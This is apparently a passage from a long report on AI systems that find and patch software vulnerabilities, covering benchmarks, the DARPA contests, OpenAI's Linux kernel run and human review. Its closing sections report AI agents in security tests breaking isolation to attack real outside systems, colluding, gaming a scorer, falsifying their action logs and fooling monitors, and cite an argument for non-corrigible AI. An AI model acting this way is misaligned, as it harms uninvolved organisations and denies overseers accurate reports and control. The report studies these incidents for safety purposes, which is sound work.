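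The rerun also tested repair separately from bug-finding. Each system received one PoV, but in the contest Atlantis could use all the PoVs it had found. With those extra PoVs, Atlantis would probably have rejected some of the patches that stopped only the original one.

### Six recent, severe vulnerabilities

PatchBench used old bugs in altered code. The security company 1Password instead tested models on vulnerabilities that had recently become public, in a study known as FLAWED. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, covers six that maintainers disclosed between March 26 and May 12, 2026, including flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Every official repair changed several files, functions or paths through the code. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that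 the team wanted severe flaws because defenders in a hurry might turn to a language model to fix them.

The team tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three settings, which ranged from a single attempt to free exploration of the code. It wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, some of which gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong repair. With 20 attempts for each combination, the total was

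2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 3 settings × 9 prompts × 20 = 6,480 patches.

The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results for the remaining attempts, and TechRadar's *Shock horror* breaks down the failures.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
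|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and kept the program's behavior | 26.0% |
| Closed it but wrongly changed the program's behavior | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Closed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

Among the patches that closed the vulnerability without adding another, 44% wrongly changed the program's behavior, for instance by rejecting valid input, and more than a third were fragile. In Spring AI, a Java framework, both models often filtered dangerous characters from user input before it reached an unsafe component. The correct repair was to replace that component, since an attacker might find an input that the filter missed.

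The 26% figure depends heavily on the prompts. The share of clean repairs rose to 31% when the model received only correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. Results also varied widely among the six vulnerabilities. With thousands of patches, the average for these six is precise, but six are too few to predict the rate for other vulnerabilities, even severe and complex ones.

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide (Wheeler, 2026), summarizes a critical review by Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong repair or forbade testing. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. The gap between 86% and 26% resembles the one in PatchBench between stopping the original PoV and solving the task, but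 the two percentages cover different sets of patches.

The grading is another weakness. Both models graded each patch, with the model that wrote it using a fresh session, and the researchers averaged the results. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. That makes the percentages unreliable, but undetected defects would put the true share of clean patches below 26%, so this flaw doesn't support the view that the study was too pessimistic.

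Both sides had commercial interests. 1Password sells security products and used the study to launch its research unit, whose page carries the headline "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review". Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching program that the study criticized. Hussain (2026) adds in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the study's three authors had all come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who had also worked there, found arithmetic errors in the study and faulted it for ignoring earlier research.

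1Password has since acknowledged that its test conditions may have limited what the models could do. The study is good evidence that models can fail on complex repairs and that bad guidance makes them perform worse, but its averages shouldn't be used as general error rates.

### What improved with newer models

Le and colleagues tested three generations of Claude on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. They judged each patch partly by the tests the project's developers added when they fixed the bug. In one case, PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of numbers, crashed on the input `range(9.9, [])`. The function was still supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` and treat the text '0' as a number. A patch that rejects all such mixed input stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it fails the developers' new test because it breaks a working feature.

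The table compares these results with PatchBench's results for older and newer models in OpenHands. The stricter test consists of the developers' new tests in the first three rows and the full PatchBench checks in the others.

| Test | Model | Stopped PoV | Passed stricter test | Failed it after stopping PoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 44% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43% |
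| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33% |
| PatchBench | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| PatchBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |
| PatchBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
| PatchBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |

In both studies, newer models repaired more bugs, and a smaller share of their crash-stopping patches failed the stricter test. Some failures in the first three rows may be harmless, because a developer's test can require a particular design that another good patch doesn't follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so current error rates are probably lower.

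Progress in preserving existing functionality was less consistent. In PatchBench, the unit-test pass rate rose from 74.6% with GPT-5 to 84.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 78.4% to 79.8% between the two Claude models. In the study by Le and colleagues, Sonnet 4.0 passed the projects' older tests on 97.3% of the bugs, while both newer models passed them on 94.6%, a difference of three bugs. A maintainer relying only on those tests could not have known that Opus 4.7 wrote better patches than Sonnet 4.0.

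## AI-written patches in real software and who approves them

In both contests, a machine or a scoring server made the final decision on a patch. In ordinary software, the decision usually involves several parties. A system generates a patch by writing the change, maintainers merge it by accepting it into the project's official source code, and the people who run the software deploy it by installing the corrected version, possibly much later. A patch that has only been generated protects nobody, so a count of "patched" vulnerabilities can mean very different things depending on which step is counted.

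### How the contest's zero-days reached maintainers

The 18 real vulnerabilities that DARPA announced in August 2025 went to maintainers through responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells a project privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced the flaws first, so people checked the findings before maintainers received them. The systems did not send the reports themselves.

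The systems had written patches for 11 of the 18 vulnerabilities. DARPA published that number on the day it named the winners, too early to know what maintainers would do with the patches. Neither that figure nor the later counts show how many patches maintainers merged unchanged, rewrote or rejected.

The share of patches that maintainers accepted would be valuable evidence, because maintainers know what their software is for and can notice changes in behavior that the contest's tests missed. Without that figure, the 11 patches show only that the systems could write repairs for flaws that nobody had planted.

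DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to apply their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that each of the seven teams could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, as it rolled out solutions.

### Systems tied to a cloud that no longer existed

By the time of that episode, in September 2025, all seven teams had published their code, and Carney told developers that "these tools are yours to use right now". *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven code bases and found that, more than half a year after the contest, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them.

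The most immediate obstacle was that Atlantis depended on the contest's Microsoft Azure cloud environment, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis needs more than 20 Azure virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and it calls Azure's software to add or remove machines while it runs. An organization with its own servers would have to rewrite the parts that depend on Azure before Atlantis could examine any files.

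Each team had also built its own version of the same support software, such as the code that tracks spending on language models or applies a patch and rebuilds the program. Each team has to update its version whenever a model provider or cloud service changes. No system was designed to let outsiders reuse one part elsewhere. A researcher who wanted to combine the fuzzer from Atlantis with the patching agents from Buttercup would have to rebuild one inside the other.

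"Largely unusable" is a little harsh, since Chin and colleagues' comparison lists local versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, and a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told DARPA that the company had released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues also had their own remedy to promote. But they include members of Team Atlanta, and their criticism is more credible because it applies most strongly to that team's system.

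Their remedy, OSS-CRS, is a platform for running such systems on ordinary machines. The user supplies a project's source code and one configuration file, which lists the systems to run and sets each one's share of the processors, memory and language-model budget. Three commands then set up the systems, compile the project and start the search. The platform blocks any language-model request that would exceed the budget. Without such limits, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour. OSS-CRS accepts any project prepared for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, which covers more than 1,000 projects.

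To check a patch, OSS-CRS restores a saved copy of the compiled program, applies the change and rebuilds only the affected parts. The CRS can then rerun the PoV and the project's regression tests. The finalists used the same kinds of check in 2025, so these have the same blind spots. Sharing PoVs between systems, which the platform supports, could make the checks stricter. One system could test its patches against crashes that another had found, much as DARPA tested patches against rivals' PoVs.

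After moving Atlantis to the platform, Chin and colleagues ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. OSS-Fuzz tests its projects continuously, so routine fuzzing had not yet caught these bugs. This is good evidence that the winning system can find flaws outside the contest, but it is little evidence about repair, because the result counts bugs rather than merged patches. OSS-CRS outputs PoVs and patches as files, and people decide whether to merge the patches.

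### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

The largest published attempt to find and repair flaws in one program this way targeted the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, hardware and permissions. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes an autonomous pipeline that generated patches for 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities. Such a flaw lets someone with a limited account on a computer become its administrator, known on Linux as root.

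Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the pipeline's stages. Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for parts worth auditing, and analyst agents read those parts for suspicious logic. Triage systems then used isolated virtual machines to check whether each suspected bug was real. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed bugs into working attacks, and the pipeline drafted patches for people to review.

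The exploit agents had to get past modern defenses, including KASLR and SMEP. KASLR loads the kernel at a random place in memory so attackers can't predict addresses. SMEP stops the kernel from executing instructions stored in an ordinary program's memory. The simple attack on the last-name program would fail against defenses like these because it jumps to a known address where the attacker has placed instructions.

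The table gives the results reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced in isolated machines | 1,724 |
| Demonstrations that leaked information | 291 |
| Working privilege-escalation exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation vulnerabilities | 948 |

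About a quarter of the suspected flaws could not be reproduced and were dropped before anyone wrote an exploit for them. Removing variants of the same flaw reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948 vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran its exploits on a standard Linux distribution with the usual protections enabled, and each of the 948 flaws gave an attacker root access there. This is stronger evidence that the flaws are real than a crash, which was enough in the 2025 final.

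The run cost $1.21 million in model use, or $1,279 for each of the 948 vulnerabilities, including the patch. In July, OpenAI had run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task and found 166 such vulnerabilities for $513,690, about $3,095 each. The October run used a newer model that OpenAI had not released, and it found more than five times as many flaws at less than half the cost per flaw, even though developers had spent another three months fixing the kernel. A project that fixes every flaw one model finds may therefore still contain many that the next model can exploit.

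### What happened to the 948 patches

There is much less evidence for the patches than for the flaws. According to OpenAI's summary of the run, the pipeline "validated and generated patches for" the vulnerabilities. "Validated" refers to the flaws, not the patches, because the pipeline's validation stage comes before the exploits and the patches. Radar Digital gives no success rate for the patches and doesn't name any tests they passed.

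OpenAI could test a patch by rerunning a working exploit on the patched kernel, but that is the same kind of check as rerunning a PoV. In the 2026 laboratory tests, a large share of the patches that passed that check were wrong. Until someone publishes the results of a stricter check, 948 is best read as the number of patches generated.

News coverage went further, with Leong writing that the experiment had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities. But maintainers had merged fixes for only 61 of them, or 6%, by the end of the ten days spent running the pipeline and analyzing its results. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 in public. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also put the share under public discussion at a third. If these groups don't overlap, 545 of the vulnerabilities, more than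 half, had reached none of these stages.

Radar Digital notes that the 61 merged fixes include independent work by Linux developers, who may have found some of the same flaws or preferred their own repairs. Ten days is also a short time to review hundreds of kernel patches, so the low percentage is not a rejection rate. The figures don't show how many of the AI-written patches maintainers accepted unchanged, rewrote or turned down.

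People made the decisions at both ends of the process. OpenAI's staff chose the kernel as the target and privilege escalation as the kind of flaw that counted. Its researchers reviewed the results before forwarding them, starting with the most serious, and by early November they had sent maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches. The maintainers decided what to merge, and then Linux distributors had to release the new kernels and administrators had to install them. The pipeline was autonomous from the search to the draft patch, roughly the same range of work as the 2025 systems.

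### Patch the Planet

OpenAI sent part of the remaining kernel work to partners in a program it had started in June with Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) presents the program as help for maintainers who receive a growing number of reports but have no more time to read them. As in the kernel run, OpenAI's models search for flaws and propose fixes, but the program puts more emphasis on human review. Trail of Bits reviewed every issue by hand before submitting it and found many false positives. Maintainers decided which patches to use.

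The program began with a five-day effort that found hundreds of issues across 19 open-source projects. Maintainers merged dozens of the patches. The number merged is more useful than the number generated, because each merge means a maintainer accepted the change. But without the number of patches offered, we can't calculate an acceptance rate. Maintainers can also merge a patch that has a subtle fault.

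A later case shows how much work can accompany a repair. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 21, 2026 describes a two-month effort on critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release, and companies including Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the details became public. A company that filters web traffic can sometimes block an attack before it reaches a site that has not yet installed the fix.

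Wiz had independently found and reported both PHP vulnerabilities covered by the effort. This weakens the assumption that a privately reported flaw can safely wait while maintainers take their time. If two groups of defenders found the same flaws at about the same time, an attacker with a similar model might have found them too.

The two efforts differ mainly in scale. In the PHP case, a coalition focused on a few vulnerabilities and could give each one weeks of expert attention. The kernel run produced 948 at once, too many for anyone to give each the same attention.

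### What human review costs

Software maintainers were already short of time before machines began sending them patches. Chin and colleagues recount that the curl project closed its bug bounty program after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google reported real bugs without supplying patches, and they called the reports "CVE slop". (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.) They would have been better off if a machine had also written good patches for those bugs.

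According to TechSpot (2026), the number of cataloged vulnerabilities fixed per Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. A new release appears every nine or ten weeks, so the rate rose from about eight a day to about 30. One developer stopped reviewing changes to the kernel's memory management, complaining that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. When a reviewer leaves, the others have more patches to read and can miss errors more easily.

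Other evidence from the same project is more favorable to AI-written patches. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in one release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small user-supplied programs, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. In November 2026, Torvalds suggested that the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to a Register article quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He may have been optimistic, since OpenAI had announced its 948 vulnerabilities only days earlier.

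The reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test needed about 45 minutes for each combination of agent and flaw. At that pace, one person would need roughly 711 hours, or about 18 working weeks, to review a patch for each of the 948 kernel flaws. At $100 an hour, each review would add $75 to the $1,279 that OpenAI spent on finding, proving and patching each flaw. Even three hours of review at $200 an hour would add $600, less than half of what OpenAI spent per flaw.

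Cost is therefore a weak argument against human approval of patches like these. Too few people know a particular part of the kernel well enough to judge a change to it, and OpenAI can't quickly increase their number by spending money. Paying maintainers, or hiring engineers to remove bad patches before maintainers review them, as Trail of Bits did, would help more than skipping the review.

Giving part of the review to a model can also save reviewers' time. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported in October that the kernel project was using AI from Meta in its reviews and no longer required contributors to label AI-assisted code. Team Atlanta's experiment with choosing among patches suggests that a model reviewer can catch some errors that tests miss. But it may also make the same mistaken assumptions as the model that wrote the patch,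 as when many agents misinterpreted the same packet length in Wireshark.

### What waiting costs

The argument for removing human approval is that attackers have become too fast for it. Anyone who compares the code before and after a published fix can see where the flaw was. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a criminal system called exploit_agent that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. It continuously monitored popular web applications for patch announcements and compared the versions before and after each one. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person. The server also held data taken from victims. Two months earlier, the same researchers had reported no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

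Two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers show how little time defenders can have. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who had probably also used language models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations. In one organization, they gained control of the whole network's accounts within minutes.

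These cases are strong evidence for deploying fixes quickly but weaker evidence for merging patches that nobody has read, because exploit_agent starts work only when a project announces a fix. By then the maintainers have finished their review, and the remaining delay comes from the people who run the software. Installing official updates automatically would shorten that delay without removing anyone's chance to reject a bad patch. Administrators would still be relying on the maintainers' judgment. If they let a CRS write and install its own patches, they would be relying on the CRS alone.

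Delay before the merge can also be dangerous. Attackers were already exploiting the PaperCut flaws before their disclosure, so every day spent preparing a fix left users exposed. Public discussion of kernel vulnerabilities may alert attackers before a fix exists. If the 299 under public discussion were separate from the 61 with merged fixes, anyone following those discussions could start work on an exploit while reviewers were still deciding on a repair.

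However, publishing a hasty patch can make this problem worse, because an incomplete repair draws attention to the faulty code while leaving it exploitable. In 1Password's test on complex vulnerabilities, about half the AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. A system like exploit_agent could compare such a patch with the original code to locate the flaw, then look for an input that the patch missed. Review takes time, but skipping it may not save any if the patch fails in this way.

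### Deploying first and rolling back

Neither of OpenAI's programs let its models install patches on other people's machines. The systems in the 2016 final deployed patches without review. Their main safeguard, which Mechanical Phish used, was to restore the original program when a patch performed badly.

This safeguard worked only for damage that DARPA could measure within a few rounds, such as failed functions or slow responses. A patch that gives the edge of an image the wrong colors or rewrites the links in an archive would not trigger it, because the program keeps running at normal speed. Restoring the old program also brings back the vulnerability, possibly after an attacker has studied the patch, and doesn't repair files the patched program has already written incorrectly.

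How much these limits matter depends on where the software runs. A short website outage is often tolerable while an administrator restores the previous version. Jennifer Roberts, who directs the ARPA-H office for resilient health systems, told DARPA that delaying patient care by even a few minutes can have drastic consequences. Roberts was describing cyberattacks on hospitals, but a faulty patch that stopped a medical device for a few minutes could do the same harm, even if the rollback then worked.

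## How much was delegated, and what neither contest tested

Nobody could approve a patch or repair a stalled system during either final, so every finalist was autonomous in that sense. But people had delegated different decisions in the two contests. Six decisions matter when a program repairs software: what goal to pursue, which software to examine, which methods to use, how to test a patch, whether to install it, and when to give up or back out. People can make each decision beforehand, write a rule for the machine to apply during the run, or let a language model choose during the run, though the 2016 teams did not have that last option.

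| Decision | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People fixed it through a formula that rewarded uptime, defense and attack | People fixed it through a formula that rewarded proofs, patches, report assessments and speed |
| Targets | People chose the programs; rules divided computing power among them | People chose the projects, harnesses and code changes; rules divided the budget; models often chose which functions to examine |
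| Methods | People wrote the exploits and defenses; rules selected among them | People chose the tools and wrote the prompts; models proposed inputs, diagnosed flaws and wrote patches |
| Acceptance test | Rules applied checks that people had chosen, which varied greatly between teams | Rules applied build, PoV and usually functional tests; in three systems a model also judged some patches |
| Deployment | Rules installed patches on running programs | Nobody deployed patches; rules decided when to submit them for scoring |
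| Stopping | People fixed the length of the game; rules withdrew patches that performed badly | People fixed deadlines and budgets; rules limited attempts; a model could end some attempts early |

The goal specified how much each kind of harm counted. In 2016, a machine that wasn't attacking anyone lost as many points from one round offline as from two rounds of being successfully attacked. Mayhem's readiness to leave known flaws in place made sense under that scoring, but it might not elsewhere. A clinic may prefer a day without its appointment system to one leak of patient records, while the operator of a ventilator may prefer a known flaw to an unplanned restart. Zhang and colleagues explain that the 2025 organizers instead weighted each submission by how much developer time it would save or waste. The scoring formula had no penalty for an outage. A CRS can't work out from source code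 how much each harm should count, so an organization that uses one has to decide.

Language models had the most freedom in choosing methods, but little control over the software around them. One libavif challenge used an unusual testing framework that stopped some systems from starting properly. PDFBox came with its own copy of a fuzzer, which replaced the one the systems had installed. Zhang and colleagues note that engineers can fix such faults case by case, and that no team tried having a language model handle them more generally. A model might therefore diagnose a flaw in PDFBox while the broken fuzzer in its own system went unnoticed.

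Teams also gave models a small part in accepting patches. In Atlantis, a model checked whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the chosen strategy. Artiphishell had a model check all its patches for superficial repairs and side effects, and FuzzingBrain did the same for patches without a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Fixed rules determined when to submit. Artiphishell waited at least an hour in case a better set of patches emerged, and BugBuster recalculated its set hourly.

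The two contests delegated different parts of the job. The 2016 machines could install patches, choosing from methods that people had written. The 2025 systems could design new repairs but could not install them.

The two results together don't show how a system that used a model to write patches and installed them itself would behave. The designers of the 2016 machines could test each defense on many programs before the final, and Mechanical Phish's patches still failed far more often in the game than in testing. A model writes a new patch for each flaw, so the system's designers can't test that patch beforehand. If a 2025 system had installed its own patches, it could have made a wider range of errors, with immediate consequences as in the 2016 game.

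### Conditions missing from the contests

Neither final involved a system that people rely on for real work. The 2016 final took place in a "specially created computer testbed" (DARPA, 2016). The 2025 final used real projects and imitated their routine. A new release triggered a full scan, a proposed code change triggered a delta scan, and a warning from an analysis tool triggered a report assessment. But no maintainer could reply that a change was confusing or conflicted with next month's release.

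Outages didn't harm any users either, and the 2016 score treated every program's downtime alike. On a real network, one failed service can stop others that depend on it, and an hour offline can do much more harm on some days than on others.

The contests were also too short to expose damage that builds up slowly. In 2016, a program stayed in play for roughly 100 minutes on average, so a patch with a slow memory leak would have looked harmless. In 2025, each patch only had to pass a set of tests.

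Neither contest tested whether a CRS could handle an unfamiliar build system. Before a CRS can test anything, it has to compile the project, and projects differ in the tools and settings they need. In the 2024 semifinal, adapting each project to the contest took a lot of engineering, so for the final the organizers switched to OSS-Fuzz, which gave every project a standard set of build instructions and harnesses. This made the contest practical but removed a task that many users would face.

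The five unscored challenges, which came without harnesses, might have tested part of that task. They included the FreeRTOS kernel and the networking library lwIP, both common in small embedded devices. Zhang and colleagues say the contest left out two steps toward full autonomy, writing harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems. They also note that the finalists had clusters of rented machines and hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge, whereas a small project may have one computer and almost no money.

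In 2025, opponents tested patches only indirectly. A PoV from one system could defeat another's patch, and Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to submit PoVs that might do so. But no published account describes a system reading a rival's patch and looking for a way around it. Zhang and colleagues' list of ideas for future contests includes a format in which systems attack one another's patches.

Reading a patch can make it much easier to defeat. In the last-name program, an attacker who saw that a patch had only enlarged the array could type a longer name, even if no system's PoV had been long enough to expose the mistake. The 2016 rules let rivals download patched programs, but few teams seem to have analyzed them.

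The last limit Zhang and colleagues name is semantic correctness, which they suggest future contests evaluate directly. That would take far more reviewing than their laboratory test did, because it would cover every finalist's patches, and the reviewers would need to know what each project was supposed to do.

### Narrow tasks or wide discretion

Software that repairs other software could in principle do its task in ways its owner would never accept. One response is to make its motives irrelevant by giving it a narrow task, isolating it from everything else and accepting only results that a machine can check. If the system can only propose changes to one program, and a separate computer tests each change, a badly motivated system should have few ways to cause harm.

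No one writing about the two contests has made this argument in full, but some of the engineers built systems that fit it. Buttercup has a fixed workflow, and according to Trail of Bits, even Theori's agents followed workflows "constrained to prevent the AI from wandering". Zhang and colleagues defend combining models with conventional tools because models still hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and give different answers on different runs. These designers were worried mainly about models' mistakes rather than their motives, but the same limits help against both.

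The opposing argument is that an attacker can choose any weakness and change plans when one attack fails, while a defender restricted to approved steps may have no suitable response. DARPA quoted Mike Walker, who ran the 2016 contest, as hoping that automation would "overcome the structural advantages of network offense". Speed alone might not be enough for that. A defender might also need to disconnect a server, cancel stolen passwords or shut down a service before any patch exists, and nobody can list all such situations in advance.

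Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, takes this line of thought much further, from programs that repair software to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Byrnes argues that well-meaning AGIs would often fail to stop hostile ones, partly because attack can be easier than defense and partly because people would not trust the defenders with enough power. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity and international coordination probably wouldn't solve this. The few remaining options on Byrnes's list are forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, creating a massive defense system, and building a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, meaning that it would not let people correct it or shut it down.

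Applying this conclusion to a program that adds bounds checks would be a stretch. The premise about trust does apply on a smaller scale, because a defender that has to wait for permission can lose to an attacker that doesn't. But Byrnes's proposal also requires people to know that a system is friendly before they give up control. A contest score can't establish that, because it shows only what a system achieved under one set of rules. Neither final gave a system any reason to choose between a higher score and the interests of people outside the contest.

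How much the two sides disagree depends on the job. The narrow approach suits repairing a known flaw fairly well, because a PoV and a set of tests provide at least a partial check, and the system can work on a copy of the code. It is a poor fit for responding to an intruder on a live network, where the right action depends on what the intruder does next, and a test can't show beforehand whether disconnecting a particular server will do more good than harm.

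### AI agents that left their security tests

In 2026, AI agents in several security evaluations entered outsiders' computer systems. These cases somewhat weaken both arguments. The agents had narrow tasks with results that a machine could check, and their testers had meant to isolate most of them.

Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). They involved four Claude models and seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. The model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it attacked real systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe.

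Anthropic found that the models kept working on the assigned exercise rather than pursuing a goal of their own, and made no attempt to hide what they did. It described their faults as recklessness and a bias toward interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. One model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't.

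These findings weaken the idea that a narrow goal is enough. The goal, retrieving one secret, was narrow, but the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Better instructions would have helped in some cases. When researchers reran parts of the first model's transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. For the second model, Claude Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the environment was real made little difference until it was unambiguous.

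Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which supports the narrow approach. But isolation isn't possible for every task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. A CRS can write and test patches on an isolated copy of the code, as the 2025 systems did. Full autonomous remediation also requires installing those patches on live services, so the CRS can't stay isolated from them.

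The case most relevant to machine-checked results involved OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, covers a July evaluation in which each agent had to exploit a given flaw and retrieve a secret as proof. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks.

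Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the correct secrets without doing the exercises, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read the record of their work. According to METR, they could have received a perfect score by submitting the secrets they had. That score would not have measured the skill it was meant to test or shown any sign of the attack.

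The agents' records were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, though all the examples it saw were small trials. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

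METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, limited its study mostly to one week of activity and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The counts are therefore approximate. The main finding is still well supported, because the team traced nearly all of a sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them.

An automated check protects the owner only if it measures the right thing and the system being checked can't tamper with it. DARPA's 2025 contest was fairly strong at preventing tampering, because the tests ran on the contest's own server, but weaker at measuring the right thing.

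Training can also teach a model to exploit this weakness. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning and flagged roughly 2% to 3% of episodes. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model recognized a rule but broke it after reasoning that the tests would not check for the violation. A patching agent that reasoned this way could delete a feature on purpose once it noticed that no functional test covered it.

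Adding a model as a reviewer does not fully solve the problem. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it believed the model's claims about being in a simulation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. This suggests that a model reviewing patches should judge the code before it sees the author's explanation, although the study did not test this on patches.

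The incidents also count against giving agents wide discretion now. The agents found options their testers had not foreseen, as a defender facing a new attack would need to do, and used them against uninvolved organizations. Byrnes's proposal concerns friendly systems, so the incidents don't refute it, but they do show how hard it is to know whether a system is friendly. Anthropic wrote that its tests before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, and it calls building tests that predict behavior in real use an open research problem.

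In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took that kind of action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act on a real network.

### Why the incidents are only indirect evidence about patching

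Unlike a CRS, which is instructed to repair software, the agents in these incidents were instructed to attack. Testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to break into a computer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the agents' task did differ from a CRS's.

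The systems in the 2025 final also had less opportunity to cause harm. DARPA restricted their network access, and their models were older and often worked in short, structured steps. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch a flaw, whereas the shortest of Anthropic's seven runs lasted about 10 hours. No published account of either final describes a system attacking anything outside the contest.

Still, the attack and repair tasks overlap. A CRS also writes attacks, called PoVs. It often receives an impossible task, such as proving a suspected flaw that doesn't exist. It must also pass an automatic test, and during the development of Atlantis some agents passed by removing the function that contained the flaw. That is a much milder way of satisfying a test without doing the job, and it may have come from poor judgment rather than intent to cheat.

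The closest evidence comes from simulations in which Anthropic gave models ordinary work in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its isolated environment in about 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The behavior therefore also occurs outside offensive exercises. It varies greatly between models that the same company released within months of one another, so a safety result for a CRS may not hold if its model is changed.

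A more direct test would give a patching agent a flaw that it can't properly repair within the files it may edit, along with access to the tests and a neighboring system. Evaluators would then record whether the agent reports failure or oversteps its limits. Anthropic already trains models on tasks with a similar obstacle and rewards them only for accepting that they can't finish. In the 2025 final, a system that reported it could not repair a flaw earned the same as one that had never found it, while a wrong patch usually lowered the score very little.
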